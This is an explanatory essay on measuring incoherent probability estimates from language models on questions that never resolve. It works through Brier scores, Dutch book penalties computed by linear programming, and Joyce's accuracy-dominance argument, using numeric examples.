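# Penalizing incoherent credences on questions that never resolve

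## Credences, scoring rules and questions without an answer

An incoherence penalty is a number that measures how far a set of degrees of belief departs from the laws of probability. It is zero if they obey those laws and positive otherwise, and anyone can calculate it from the stated numbers without knowing which of the beliefs are true. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to a set of bets that is sure to lose money. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce began a second line of argument, based on accuracy instead of money. In the 2020s researchers began to apply both lines of argument to language models, which will produce a probability for almost any claim on request, including claims nobody knows how to check.

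A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is 70% sure that she switched off the gas, and so has a credence of 0.7 that she did. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has degrees of belief in the sense that a person does. The penalties apply to the numbers a model states, whether or not those numbers reflect such beliefs.

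### Scoring a credence

A credence is usually scored after its question resolves, meaning that the answer becomes known. Forecasting benchmarks are carefully designed so that their questions resolve. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents built on language models, every question has resolution criteria that specify the exact event, the source of the measurement and the date the question is settled.

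A scoring rule measures how inaccurate a credence is once the answer is known. The most common rule in this field is the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth value, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow, her score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and scores for several claims are added up or averaged. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it rains, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecast with no information in it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an average score of 0.141 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a sample of machine-written questions, and 0.132 when the forecasts drew on a breakdown of each question into subquestions.

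Squaring the distance matters because the plain distance would reward exaggeration. Suppose the same forecaster, whose credence is 0.8, uses that credence to calculate the score she should expect from announcing various numbers. Under the Brier score, announcing 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Announcing either 1 or 0.6 gives 0.20, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Under the plain distance, announcing 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.32 and announcing 1 gives 0.20, so she does best by pretending to be certain.

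The same holds for any credence. If her credence is p and she announces q, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it is zero exactly when q equals p. A scoring rule with this feature is called strictly proper, meaning that when expected scores are calculated with any probability function, that function scores better than every other. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the credence given to whatever turned out true, is strictly proper too. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit, so a single wrongly recorded answer can outweigh everything else. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the Brier score instead of the logarithmic one because some of its recorded answers were expected to be wrong.

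People use scoring rules in two ways. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), describes how economists treat a score as a fine: an employer might dock a meteorologist's pay by the amount of her score to get honest predictions. Joyce himself uses scoring rules to measure, as a third party, how good a set of credences is, and doesn't suggest that anyone chooses beliefs to lower a score. Evaluating a language model is close to Joyce's use, but training one on its scores is the economists' use, so the incentives matter. The prompt for agents in *Forecast-Dojo* includes a warning that under a proper rule both overconfidence and reflexive hedging will worsen their scores.

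### Questions that nobody can score

We can't apply a scoring rule to a credence if the question never gets an answer. A question can go unanswered in at least three ways, which differ in how much a patient investigator could do about them.

Some forecasts take a long time to resolve. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that asks language models new questions about the future, has resolution dates from seven days to ten years away. Until a question taken from a prediction market resolves, the benchmark scores the model by the squared distance between its forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast on the same platform. This is reasonable because crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. It is much less reasonable for a question about the year 2100, because the date is too far off for that to have happened. Such a question will still have an answer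 one day, and in the meantime one can score the same forecaster on similar questions that resolve sooner.

In other cases the event has passed, but the evidence was lost or never collected. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives the example of the claim that no leprechaun appeared in the author's bedroom two minutes ago, made himself a cup of soup and vanished. The claim has a definite truth value and most people would give it a credence close to 1, but no remaining evidence could settle it. More realistic cases arise when people try to resolve questions in bulk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* contains a question about whether a certain event took place between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The automatic resolvers got it wrong, because failing to find a report of an event on Google doesn't establish that it didn't happen.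 Substantial effort might have settled that question. Researchers usually discard such questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* dropped 2,095 of 4,762 questions because its resolver, a language model with web search, either could not settle them or disagreed with the articles they came from. Scores from a data set built this way measure a forecaster's accuracy on questions that are easy to look up.

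Philosophical questions are the hardest case because people lack an agreed method for answering them as well as an answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual questions" for questions with no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted way of resolving them, on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Its examples include whether utilitarianism is the best ethical theory and whether humans have free will. It excludes unproved mathematical conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis, where people know what would count as an answer even if nobody knows the answer.

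Sources disagree about how much long-dated forecasts differ from philosophy. The announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, from the same research group, places forecasts of far-future events in the same category as philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, distinguishes the two more sharply. He grants that data about the far future is hard to get now, but points out that one can grade shorter or older forecasts and learn something about the reasoning that produced them. In philosophy, and above all in ethics, that feedback never comes. Scoring against the crowd does not solve the problem either, because a consensus among philosophers may be wrong. For scoring, Carlsmith's distinction seems right, since a ten-year forecast can be checked after ten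 years, while philosophy has no agreed way to check an answer.

### Why anyone wants to grade such credences

Some researchers care about these questions because they expect to rely on AI systems for work that is full of them. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, hope that AI systems will help people understand the risks of AI and plan for them. They observe that many of the tasks involved have no practical empirical feedback. Training depends heavily on reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at these tasks. Carlsmith is concerned with decisions further off, such as early choices about space colonization or about how to govern the world after very capable AI arrives. He thinks that if good policy there depends on having "reasonable credences" over rival positions, and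 the AI systems involved do not have them, the resulting mistakes could become permanent.

Such credences could be graded on whether they are consistent with one another. This approach rests on an observation Oesterheld makes in *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*. People disagree about whether insects are conscious, so they cannot agree on which answer to reward, but they agree much more readily about which answers are consistent. Nobody needs a theory of consciousness to see that "insects are conscious and feel pain" cannot be more probable than "insects are conscious". Software can check many such relations, and Oesterheld hopes that they might eventually serve as a reward in training. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether rewarding consistency would make a model better at philosophy.

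### Worlds and coherence

The laws of probability state which credences go together. For a finite stock of claims that contains the negation of each of its members, and the "and" and "or" of any two, there are three:

1. A logical truth has credence 1 and a contradiction has credence 0.
2. Every other credence lies between 0 and 1.
3. For any claims X and Y, the credence in "X or Y" plus the credence in "X and Y" equals the credence in X plus the credence in Y.

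The third law implies that the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If Y is the negation of X, then "X or Y" is a logical truth, with credence 1, and "X and Y" is a contradiction, with credence 0.

Real forecasters, human or machine, never give credences for a complete stock of claims. They answer the handful of questions put to them. To test a handful one needs the notion of a world, which is one way of assigning true or false to all the claims under test that their logical relations allow. A claim and its negation have two worlds between them. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and listing the claim first, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two unrelated claims A and B, tested along with "A and B", have four:

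| World | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three yes-or-no claims could in principle have eight combinations of truth values, and logic rules out the other four.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines a set of credences as coherent if some probability distribution over the worlds would produce it. Equivalently, the credences are a weighted average of the worlds, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, if the four worlds in the table have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then A has a credence of 0.7 because it is true in the first two worlds. B is true in the first and third, so its credence is 0.6, and "A and B" is true only in the first, so its credence is 0.4. These three credences are therefore coherent.

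If the last number drops to 0.2 and the other two stay the same, world 1 must have weight 0.2. World 2 then needs 0.5 to bring A up to 0.7, and world 3 needs 0.4 to bring B up to 0.6. These weights already add up to 1.1, so no distribution fits and the set is incoherent. Any two of the three numbers would be coherent on their own, so a test must check all three together to find the fault.

Joyce describes the geometry for three claims of which exactly one must be true. Each possible world is a point in space, and the coherent credences fill the triangle with those points as corners. Credences that add up to more or less than 1 lie off the triangle. For a claim and its negation, the coherent credences form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

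Many sets of credences are coherent, including some that no sensible person would hold. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) emphasizes that one can check coherence without knowing which events occur, and proposes penalizing language models for incoherence on that basis. But Andrews also warns that a model could pass every coherence test and still have terrible beliefs.

### The running example

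Someone might have a credence of 0.7 in a philosophical thesis, such as that humans have free will, and a credence of 0.5 in its negation. A person who saw the two numbers side by side would probably correct one of them. But a language model may never see both, because in the tests that Cooper and colleagues describe, separate instances of a model answer the related questions, and nothing forces their answers to be consistent.

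The two credences add up to 1.2, so the pair lies off the line and no weighting of the two worlds produces it. An opponent could offer someone with these credences a set of bets that loses them money in either world (a Dutch book), and another pair of credences is more accurate in either world (accuracy dominance). Both claims assume that "A is true" and "A is false" are the only worlds to consider, which is open to doubt when A is a philosophical thesis.

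At least one coherent pair of credences scores better than 0.7 and 0.5 in both of those worlds, so we can penalize the original pair without knowing whether A is true.

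## The betting penalty: computing a guaranteed loss

The older of the two penalties treats a credence as a price. If an agent has credence p in a claim, a bet on the claim with stake b costs b × p and pays b if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that humans have free will should therefore think 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if they do, and be as willing to sell the bet at that price as to buy it. Skyrms explains in *Coherence* that de Finetti built his theory of personal probability on such prices in 1937. In that theory, your probability for a claim is the value to you of a contract that pays one unit if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

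A bettor who buys a bet from this agent makes a profit of b × (w − p), where w is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If he sells her a bet instead, b is negative. A Dutch book is a set of bets at her credences that earns him a profit in every world.

Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in the free will thesis and 0.5 in its negation. The bettor sells her a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she gets $1 back and is 20 cents poorer whether or not humans have free will. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both bets from her instead.

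### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

For a finite set of claims, a Dutch book exists against a set of credences if and only if the credences are incoherent. The Dutch Book Theorem is the result that incoherent credences are open to a Dutch book, and its converse is that coherent credences are not. Ramsey had the idea first, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned only in passing that someone who violates the probability axioms could have a book made against him. De Finetti then proved it as a theorem.

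The converse, that coherent credences allow no Dutch book, is easier to prove. Coherent credences are a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds. For any set of bets at these credences, we can average the bettor's profit over the worlds using the same weights. A bet with stake b on a claim with credence p contributes b × (average truth value − p). The average truth value is p, so every bet contributes zero and the average profit is zero. If the bettor made money in every world, the average would be positive, so no set of bets can guarantee him a profit.

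For the other half, think of the credences as a point p in space, with one coordinate for each claim. As in Joyce's triangle, the coherent credences fill a solid shape with the worlds as its corners. If p is incoherent it lies outside the shape, and some point q in the shape is nearest to it. Let the bettor stake qᵢ − pᵢ on each claim i. He then buys bets on claims whose credences are lower than in q and sells bets on those whose credences are higher. In a world w his profit is

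Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(wᵢ − pᵢ) = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(wᵢ − qᵢ).

The first sum on the right is the squared distance from p to q, which is positive. The second sum can't be negative. If it were negative, a small step from q towards w would reach a point closer to p, and that point would also be coherent, because it lies on the line between two coherent points. But q is the nearest coherent point to p. So the bettor's profit in every world is at least the squared distance from p to q, and he has a Dutch book.

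The nearest coherent point to credences of 0.7 and 0.5 is (0.6, 0.4). Under the recipe, the bettor stakes −0.1 on each claim, which means he sells a ten-cent bet on each. He makes 0.02 in both worlds, which equals 0.1² + 0.1².

A betting penalty needs both the Dutch Book Theorem and its converse. The theorem says that for any incoherent set of credences, some set of bets that are fair by those credences guarantees a loss. The converse says that no such set of bets exists for coherent credences, so the penalty never applies to them.

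### From the theorem to a number

The size of a Dutch book doesn't by itself measure incoherence, because a bettor who multiplies his stakes by ten also multiplies his profit by ten. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) point out in *Measures of incoherence* that the stakes reflect how much the gambler wants to bet more than how incoherent his victim is. The usual remedy is to limit the stakes and find the most profitable Dutch book within that limit.

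Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a limit on the total stake. The bettor chooses the stakes b₁, …, bₙ to make his guaranteed profit t as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

- b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ t in every world w
- |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Under the first condition, the bettor makes at least t whatever happens. The second limits his total stakes, counting bets he sells as well as bets he buys. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and all the conditions can be written using only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The absolute values can be removed by writing each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold. Standard software solves such programs exactly. Since the bettor can always stake nothing, the largest t is never below zero, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when the credences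 are coherent.

The same number has a second meaning that doesn't mention bets. It is the largest gap on any single claim between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones, where "nearest" means that this largest gap is as small as possible:

guaranteed profit = minimum over coherent q of the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

One can prove this by treating the bet as a game. The bettor chooses his stakes, and then a second player chooses the world so as to keep his profit down. It makes no difference if the second player may choose a weighted mixture of worlds and pay out the average, since an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. Each mixture corresponds to a coherent set of credences q, and the bettor's average profit is then

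b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ).

Von Neumann's minimax theorem and its later extensions imply that reversing the order of play does not change the value of the game, because the profit is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. The second player now announces q before the bettor bets. The bettor's best response is to put his whole stake on the claim where q and p differ most, buying if q is higher and selling if it is lower, which earns him exactly that difference. The second player therefore picks the q that makes the largest difference as small as possible.

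Andrews and Sarkar prove the result this way, but it was known before they applied it to language models. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove a version that also covers conditional credences and credences given as intervals.

In the free will example, the bettor makes 0.2 on two bets with a total stake of 2, so his guaranteed profit is 0.1 per unit staked. The nearest coherent credences to 0.7 and 0.5 are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away. Any other coherent pair changes one of the credences by more than 0.1. For example, (0.65, 0.35) changes the 0.7 by only 0.05 but the 0.5 by 0.15.

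Andrews and Sarkar asked a language model about a stock's return on a future day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

To exploit this, the bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a unit on the wide one. He pays about 0.2611 and receives about 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of his bets pays a third of a unit and he owes the same amount on the bet he sold. If it falls outside, nobody pays anything. Either way he keeps about 0.011. The matching repair raises the credence in each narrow range by 0.011 and lowers the credence in the wide range by the same amount.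 The model had answered other questions about the same return, but the best set of bets used only these three.

The program often leaves claims out. Schervish and colleagues consider credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 in three events of which exactly one must happen. Selling bets on all three earns 0.6 on a total stake of 3, or 0.2 per unit. Selling only the second and third earns 0.5 on a total stake of 2, or 0.25 per unit, so adding the first bet would lower the profit per unit. The nearest coherent credences are 0, 0.55 and 0.45, which differ from the original credences by 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25.

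### Other ways to limit the stakes

Besides a limit on the total stake, Schervish and colleagues consider a limit on the largest single stake. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, the bettor's guaranteed profit is 0.1 when the total stake is limited to 1 and 0.2 when each stake is limited to 1. They also consider adding up the most that one party could lose on each bet and limiting that total, either for the agent or for the bettor.

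The choice can change which of two agents is more incoherent. Suppose that one agent has credences of 0.45 and 0.40 in a claim and its negation, while another has a credence of 0.2 in each of four events of which exactly one must happen. The bettor should buy every bet in both cases, and simple arithmetic gives these guaranteed profits:

| Limit of 1 on | 0.45 and 0.40 | Four credences of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
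| Total stake | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Each stake | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Total the agent could lose | 0.130 | 0.063 |
| Total the bettor could lose | 0.176 | 0.250 |

The first agent is more incoherent by the first and third measures, and the second agent by the other two.

De Bona and Finger explain the difference between the first two rows. When the total stake is limited, the guaranteed loss is the largest single gap between the agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones, as in the proof above. When each stake is limited separately, the loss is the sum of the gaps, and the nearest coherent credences are those that minimize this sum. The second agent's credences in the four claims add up to 0.2 less than 1, so each gap can be small even though the sum is not.

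Whether it is better to limit the total stake or each stake depends on what the penalty is for. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, and makes the same mistake about a second, unrelated claim. The second mistake doubles her penalty from 0.2 to 0.4 if each stake is limited, but leaves it at 0.1 if the total is limited, because the bettor gains nothing by splitting his money between two equally good Dutch books. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued for a limit on each stake because she thinks limits on the total give unreasonable results in some cases. That seems right if the aim is to reward every correction, because with a limit on the total, fixing a small fault doesn't lower the penalty while a larger one remains. But with a limit on each stake, the penalty is the sum of the gaps, which tends to grow with the number of questions, so it is hard to compare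 across tests of different lengths.

Limits on possible losses have odder consequences. Suppose an agent has positive credence in a contradiction. She will pay for a bet that can never win, so she is certain to lose the most she could lose. The guaranteed profit per dollar of her possible losses is 1 whether her credence is 0.01 or 0.9, but 0 if her credence is 0. With a limit on stakes, her penalty equals her credence. A limit on the bettor's possible losses can even make the penalty infinite, as De Bona and Finger note. If an agent is certain of both a claim and its negation, the bettor can sell her a bet on each at full price. He can't lose on either bet, so the limit doesn't restrict how many he sells.

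De Bona and Finger also show that one can't always trace a penalty to the smallest groups of credences that are incoherent on their own, because a credence outside these groups can matter too. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.51 in "A and B", 0.5 in "A and not B", and 0.8 in A. The first two are incoherent together because they add up to more than 1. The third is coherent with either of them alone, so it belongs to no such group. But if the agent lowers the 0.51 to 0.5, the first two become coherent and imply a credence of 1 in A instead of 0.8. The three credences together still allow a guaranteed profit of 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067. A penalty that ignored the credence in A would shrink towards zero as 0.51 fell to 0.5, and then jump. So a penalty that is zero only for coherent credences and changes smoothly with them can't ignore the credences outside these groups.

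A smaller guaranteed loss doesn't always lead to better decisions either. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek considers a man who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. A bettor can guarantee a win of 0.3 per unit from him. If he moved both credences to 0.5, the bettor could no longer guarantee a win. He must then choose between an option worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if tails, and an option worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. At the coin's true chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If he relies on his original credence in heads, he correctly chooses the second. With both credences at 0.5, he chooses the first. Konek concludes that the size of the guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, even though being open to any guaranteed loss is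 a defect.

### How hard the computation is

The linear program has one condition for each world and can be solved in time polynomial in the number of worlds and claims. Solving it takes little compute when there are few worlds. The stock example has only four, because its questions divide a day's return into four ranges, and that number stays the same however many combinations of ranges the model has to judge.

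The computation is harder when the claims are arbitrary logical formulas. A few dozen formulas might mention thirty independent yes-or-no statements, which produce 2³⁰ worlds, over a billion. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether credences over such formulas are coherent "probabilistic satisfiability". It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

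If n credences are coherent, then some distribution that gives positive weight to at most n + 1 worlds produces them, as De Bona and Finger note, so a short list of worlds and weights is enough to prove coherence. Finding that list may be hard, because the standard hard problem of logic, deciding whether any assignment of truth values makes a formula true, is a special case. A credence of 1 in a single formula is coherent exactly when such an assignment exists.

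The worst case need not arise in practice. Column generation starts with a handful of worlds and adds another only when it would improve the solution. De Bona and Finger cite work that handles thousands of probabilities this way.

One can also limit the bettor to at most k claims at a time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint on training language models against Dutch books, considers this case. For a fixed k, the computation needed to check every permitted set of bets grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight worlds.

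This shortcut misses some incoherence. The earlier credences of 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" are coherent two at a time, so a bettor limited to two claims can't exploit them. A bettor who can use all three sells a bet on A and a bet on B, buys a bet on "A and B", and makes at least 0.1 on a total stake of 3. Raising k never lowers the penalty, which reaches its full value once k equals the number of claims.

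### Andrews's proposal

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the value of the linear program as the penalty for incoherence in language models. The tester starts with a set of worlds and builds events out of them, such as rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York, so the logical relations between the events are known from the start. The tester then asks the model for the probability of each event and runs the program on the answers. The result can serve as an evaluation score or as a penalty in training.

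Andrews is drawn to de Finetti's theorem because it holds in both directions. A model whose probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1 might still fail some other coherence test. But if the value of the program is zero, some probability distribution fits all the model's answers, so no further coherence test on those answers could find a fault, though new questions could still reveal one. The value also changes continuously with the model's answers, so a small improvement in them never causes a jump in the penalty.

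Andrews recommends giving the model a single role in each batch of questions, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that credences expressed in different roles have to agree. Within a role, the tester should word the same question in several ways and count any disagreement between the answers as incoherence. A second model could look for questions that the first is likely to answer incoherently. The article reports no experiments, but Andrews and Sarkar later ran the program on forecasts from fifteen language models.

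### An agent who refuses to bet

An obvious objection is that nobody has to bet. A person who never gambles loses no money to the bettor, however incoherent her credences are, and a language model has no money to lose. Andrews and Sarkar state explicitly that their "profits" measure incoherence and are not financial returns, since nobody can trade on the model's predictions.

The usual reply is that the bets only reveal an existing fault. Skyrms describes coherence as consistent valuation, so that a contract certain to pay a pound of gold should be priced at a pound of gold. In the free will example, a $1 bet on the thesis and a $1 bet on its negation together pay $1 no matter what. The agent values the two bets at 70 cents and 50 cents, yet she would presumably value the pair at $1. She has therefore given the same thing two values, $1.20 and $1, even if nobody ever offers her a bet.

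On this view incoherence resembles logical inconsistency. David Christensen defends such a reading in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, where he compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q" with believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, makes the analogy more exact. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. Mahtani calls an agent incoherent if she would accept a set of bets as fair even though it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard the Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability succeed, but a similar argument for deferring to one's own future credences fails.

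The reply is contested in at least two places. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains that every argument of this kind has a mathematical theorem as one of its three premises. The theorem is secure, so critics target the link between credences and bets. Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) objects that such arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and it is not clear that preferences bear on whether beliefs are reasonable. Even if a credence of 0.7 commits someone to a price of 70 cents, that commitment concerns what she should want and may not show whether her credence is reasonable.

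The other disputed assumption is that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. This can fail for large sums, because a second million is worth less to most people than the first. Schervish and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring bets to be fair only when the stakes are small enough. But an agent could also deny that she has to value a package by adding up its parts. Insisting that she must do so for a pair of bets, one that pays if a claim is true and one that pays if it is false, comes close to assuming the third law of probability, which the argument is supposed to establish. A further problem is that nobody may ever be able to settle bets on philosophical claims.

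I find the valuation reply persuasive against someone who merely dislikes gambling, but not against someone who rejects adding up the prices.

The guaranteed profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent credences, so one can compute it without assuming any link between credences and prices. Someone who rejects that link needs a different reason to want the distance to be small.

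## The accuracy penalty: what dominance proves and what it leaves open

Someone with a credence of 0.7 that humans have free will and 0.5 that they do not is less accurate than she could be, whichever is true. According to the accuracy argument, which does not involve prices, this is the fault in her credences. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, grants that incoherent credences lead to inconsistent preferences but doubts that this makes them defective as beliefs. He quotes Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, who wrote that a sure loss of money "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs".

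The mathematics is older than the argument. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage described a game in which a player who cares only about money receives a dollar for writing down a number for each of several claims. Once it is known which claims are true, she pays back her average Brier score in dollars. In Joyce's example, she writes 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation, which costs her 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Writing 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost her a penny less in either case. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of numbers, there is another set that would cost the player less whichever claims turn out to be true.

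Joyce keeps de Finetti's theorem but removes the money, so he has to justify his choice of scoring rule. De Finetti could choose whichever rule suited him, because someone who wants to keep their money will try to lower any fine. A believer who wants accurate credences has a reason to lower her score only if the score measures accuracy.

### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Credences should be accurate, and a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth value.
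2. A continuous, strictly proper scoring rule measures how inaccurate they are.
3. Credences are defective if some other set dominates them, meaning that it is more accurate in every world.

A theorem shows that, under any rule of the kind in the second premise, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. Together with the premises, this implies that incoherent credences are defective in a way that coherent ones are not.

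Joyce supports the first premise by distinguishing guesses from estimates. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats is either right or wrong, but an estimate can be close. An estimate of 3.27 hits may be good even though no player can get 3.27 hits. Joyce regards a credence as an estimate of a truth value, so a credence of 0.7 in a true claim is better than one of 0.6, although neither equals 1.

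This premise rules out some credences without any squaring. A credence of 1.2 is further from both 0 and 1 than a credence of 1.1, so nobody should have it. But the premise by itself doesn't rule out 0.7 and 0.5, because lowering either number brings it closer to the truth in one world and takes it further away in the other. We need a scoring rule to weigh a gain on one claim against a loss on another.

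Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony had earlier tried to defend coherence by appeal to calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the claims someone believes to degree 0.7 are true. Joyce rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy because a person can be well calibrated and still be far from the truth. Suppose five of ten claims are true. A credence of 0.5 in all ten is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.25. Credences of 0.9 in the five true claims and 0.1 in the five false ones are less well calibrated but closer to the truth, with an average score of 0.01.

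For the second premise, Joyce adapts an argument from Allan Gibbard. If a scoring rule is not strictly proper, someone with certain coherent credences will expect some other credences to be at least as accurate as her own. In the worst case she expects them to be more accurate, so her own beliefs give her a reason not to rely on those beliefs. Joyce compares her to someone who believes "X, but I don't believe X". Joyce thinks no acceptable rule should put someone in this position when her credences are clearly reasonable. And any coherent credences could be reasonable for somebody, since a person might know the objective chances of several outcomes and nothing else relevant to them.

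The third premise needs some care because in some choices every option is worse than another. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, discusses one such case, Name Your Fortune, in which you name any number and receive that much of whatever you value. A larger number would always have been better, yet it seems harsh to call every choice irrational. On a safer principle, an option is irrational only if it is dominated by an option that nothing else dominates. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, state the norm for credences in this form. The theorem meets this condition because the dominating credences are coherent and nothing dominates them.

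### Proof for the Brier score

The Brier case needs only the geometry behind the Dutch Book Theorem. Let p be an incoherent set of credences and q the nearest coherent set. For any world w, expanding the square gives

Σ (wᵢ − pᵢ)² = Σ (wᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² + 2 Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(wᵢ − qᵢ).

The left side is the Brier score of p in world w, and the first sum on the right is the score of q. The proof of de Finetti's theorem showed that the last sum is never negative. So q has a lower score than p in every world, by at least the squared distance between them.

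No other credences can guarantee a bigger improvement. Since q is coherent, it is a weighted average of the worlds. Take any rival r and average its improvement on p over the worlds, using the same weights. The average is

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² − Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ)²,

which is at most the squared distance from p to q. An improvement that r achieves in every world can't be larger than its average improvement. The same formula shows that nothing dominates a coherent set. If p is coherent then q is p itself and the first sum is zero, so any rival does worse than p on average, and therefore in at least one world.

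The squared distance to the nearest coherent credences can therefore serve as an accuracy penalty. It equals the largest reduction in Brier score that is guaranteed whichever world is actual.

Here are the scores for the free will example, added up over the thesis A and its negation, along with three coherent alternatives:

| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
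| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, has a penalty 0.02 lower than the original pair's in both worlds, and 0.02 is also the squared distance between the two pairs. Few other coherent pairs dominate the original. If x is the credence in A, a coherent pair's penalty is 2(1 − x)² if A is true and 2x² if A is false. The original pair's penalties are 0.34 and 0.74. A coherent pair improves on the first only if x is above about 0.588, and on the second only if x is below about 0.608. Someone who moves to 0.5 and 0.5 becomes coherent, but she is less accurate than before if humans do have free will.

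In some worlds the improvement is larger than the penalty. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) consider a forecaster who gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another that must happen if the first does, as with snow tomorrow and snow this week. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08. Adopting them improves the score by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the second happens. Predd and colleagues compare the forecaster with someone who gives 0.6 and 0.9. Those credences also dominate the forecaster's, but guarantee an improvement of only 0.035.

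For a larger set of claims, one searches for the weights on the worlds that bring the weighted average of their truth values closest to the stated credences. This search is a quadratic program, whereas the betting penalty requires a linear program. Standard software can solve both if there aren't too many worlds. The earlier credences of 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" have a penalty of about 0.0033. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233.

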